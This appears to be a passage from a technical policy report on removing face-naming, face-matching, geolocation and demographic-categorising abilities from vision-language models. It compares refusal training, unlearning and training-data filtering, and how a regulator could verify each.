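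None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can unlearn face matching, and it isn't obvious what the forget set would contain. A developer can list the pictures of one actor, but every captioned picture of a person contributes to a model's ability to tell faces apart. Without a set of examples to leave out, "as if it had never trained on them" has no clear meaning. A developer could instead train the encoder to give every face the same vector. That would prevent face matching, but the model could no longer describe a blind user's expression or tell the people in a photograph apart.

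Geolocation is harder still. There appears to be no published attempt to unlearn it. The defences of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues change the photograph and leave the model alone, as does *GeoShield* (2025). GeoShield assumes that it can split a picture's vector $z$ into two parts,

$$z = z_{\text{geo}} + z_{\text{non-geo}}$$

where the second part holds everything except the location. To estimate it, GPT-4o describes the picture without mentioning any geographic clues. In principle, a developer could train a model to ignore $z_{\text{geo}}$. But that part includes the language on a sign, the style of a building and the plants beside a road, which users need for translation, history homework and gardening advice. A more realistic aim would be to remove only fine detail, so that a model could name the city but not the street. Even that would take away directions and landmark names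 that people want.

Removing the ability to categorise people has the same problem. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) cites earlier work showing that face recognition vectors reveal a person's sex and age even when developers trained the network only to tell people apart. A developer who kept face matching for a useful purpose, such as sorting a family album, would probably also keep much of the information needed for categorising. Guesses based on a crucifix or a tax form don't use the face, so changing how a model processes faces wouldn't affect them.

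### Filtering the data before training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by keeping names or faces out of the training data. Further training can't revive what the model never learned, though someone could still teach it new faces.

The filter has to be very thorough for famous people. If a person has $n$ captioned pictures and the filter catches a share $c$ of them, the number left is

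$$n(1-c)=5{,}000\times(1-0.99)=50$$

for someone with 5,000 pictures and a filter that catches 99%. Fifty may still be enough for a model to learn the name, as Hintersdorf and colleagues' LAION tests suggest. For someone with one picture online, the same filter works 99% of the time. Filtering therefore protects obscure people best, and they are also the people least likely to ask for removal.

Webster and Furon's tests of models trained on DataComp's blurred pictures suggest that blurring faces helps only if the blur is strong enough. Developers can also rewrite the text in the training data. According to *PrivMark* (2026), which proposes a way to steer models away from private answers, a project called Safe-LLaVA did this with captions and question-answer pairs from LLaVA's training data that mention a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. One version of the Safe-LLaVA data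 removes those references and keeps the rest of the description, and another replaces the answer with a refusal. A model trained on the first version sees fewer examples of people being labelled but still learns about the rest of the scene. It may have learned the same labels earlier, though, because LLaVA starts from an image encoder and a language model already trained on other data.

It is unclear how much such filtering reduces general ability, and this is a serious gap in the evidence. No published study seems to compare two otherwise identical VLMs, one trained on ordinary pictures and one on pictures without faces or names. The nearest evidence is from *Seeing Without Exposing* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies pictures that people send to a finished model. It shows that crude masking can lead VLMs to give implausible answers about the rest of the scene. Its alternative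 replaces a face or a printed name with a realistic substitute and leaves the surroundings nearly unchanged. Developers could do the same to training pictures, but processing billions of them with an image generator would be expensive, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the effect on training.

Removing people's names from training captions would probably harm a model less than removing faces from the images. A caption that reads "an actor at a film festival" still teaches a model about actors and festivals. The model would lose the ability to name public figures, which some companies already tell their models not to use. Removing location names would do more harm, because a model that never learned which city has yellow trams would be worse at answering ordinary travel questions.

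### What a regulator could check

A regulator can measure refusals by sending requests, but this can be a misleading test of removal. In FIUBench, the model that revealed the fewest keywords kept the most traces of the information it was meant to forget. An inspector needs the model's word probabilities to find those traces and its weights to test relearning. Open-weight models provide both, but a company would have to grant special access to a closed model.

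Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt. If a model names a person in none of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%, since

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

and an attacker might find a better question than the inspector did. For filtering, the regulator can also inspect the data and the program that cleaned them, then test the finished model. The blurred DataComp pictures show why it should do both.

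The table compares the three approaches for each ability. An asterisk marks a judgement that rests on argument alone, without a direct test.

| Ability and approach | Strength of removal | Survival in open weights | Side effects | Could a regulator verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming: refusal training | Hides names without removing them | Poor; users can retrain it* | Blocks harmless requests too | Refusals yes, removal no |
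| Naming: unlearning | Strong for three celebrities with the best method | From a dozen to about 600 pictures to undo | From almost none to losing nearly every name | Partly, with traces and relearning tests |
| Naming: data filtering | Good if thorough; weak blurring fails | Good, until someone adds new faces* | Can't name public figures; wider cost unknown* | Yes, by checking both data and model* |
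| Matching: refusal training | Chat only; the encoder can still match | Poor, because users can run the encoder alone | Blocks useful comparisons, such as family albums* | In chat yes; the encoder needs its own test* |
| Matching: unlearning | Probably little when the target is one person* | Unknown | Poorer descriptions of people if it worked* | Yes, with mixed pairs of strangers* |
| Matching: data filtering | Little from removing names; more from strong blurring* | Good if the encoder never sees clear faces* | Poorer reading of expressions and appearance* | Yes, with the same pairs* |
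| Locating: refusal training | Weak; models often reveal too much | Poor; users can retrain it* | Withholds harmless locations | Partly; people must first agree on the right answers |
| Locating: unlearning | No known attempt | Unknown | Loss of knowledge about signs, buildings and plants* | Yes, with new photographs* |
| Locating: data filtering | Weak unless it removes most outdoor scenes* | Good if it worked* | Severe for travel, translation and landmarks* | Yes, with new photographs* |
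| Categorising: refusal training | Uneven; stereotypes remain in drawings and stories | Poor; users can retrain it* | Can block descriptions that blind people need | Partly, across several kinds of task |
| Categorising: unlearning | Doubtful, as face vectors also carry age and sex* | Unknown | Poorer descriptions of people* | Partly; objects also reveal traits* |
| Categorising: data filtering | Partial; removes labels but not visual clues* | Moderate; a little training could restore labels* | Less detail about people; wider cost unknown* | Data yes, remaining ability partly* |
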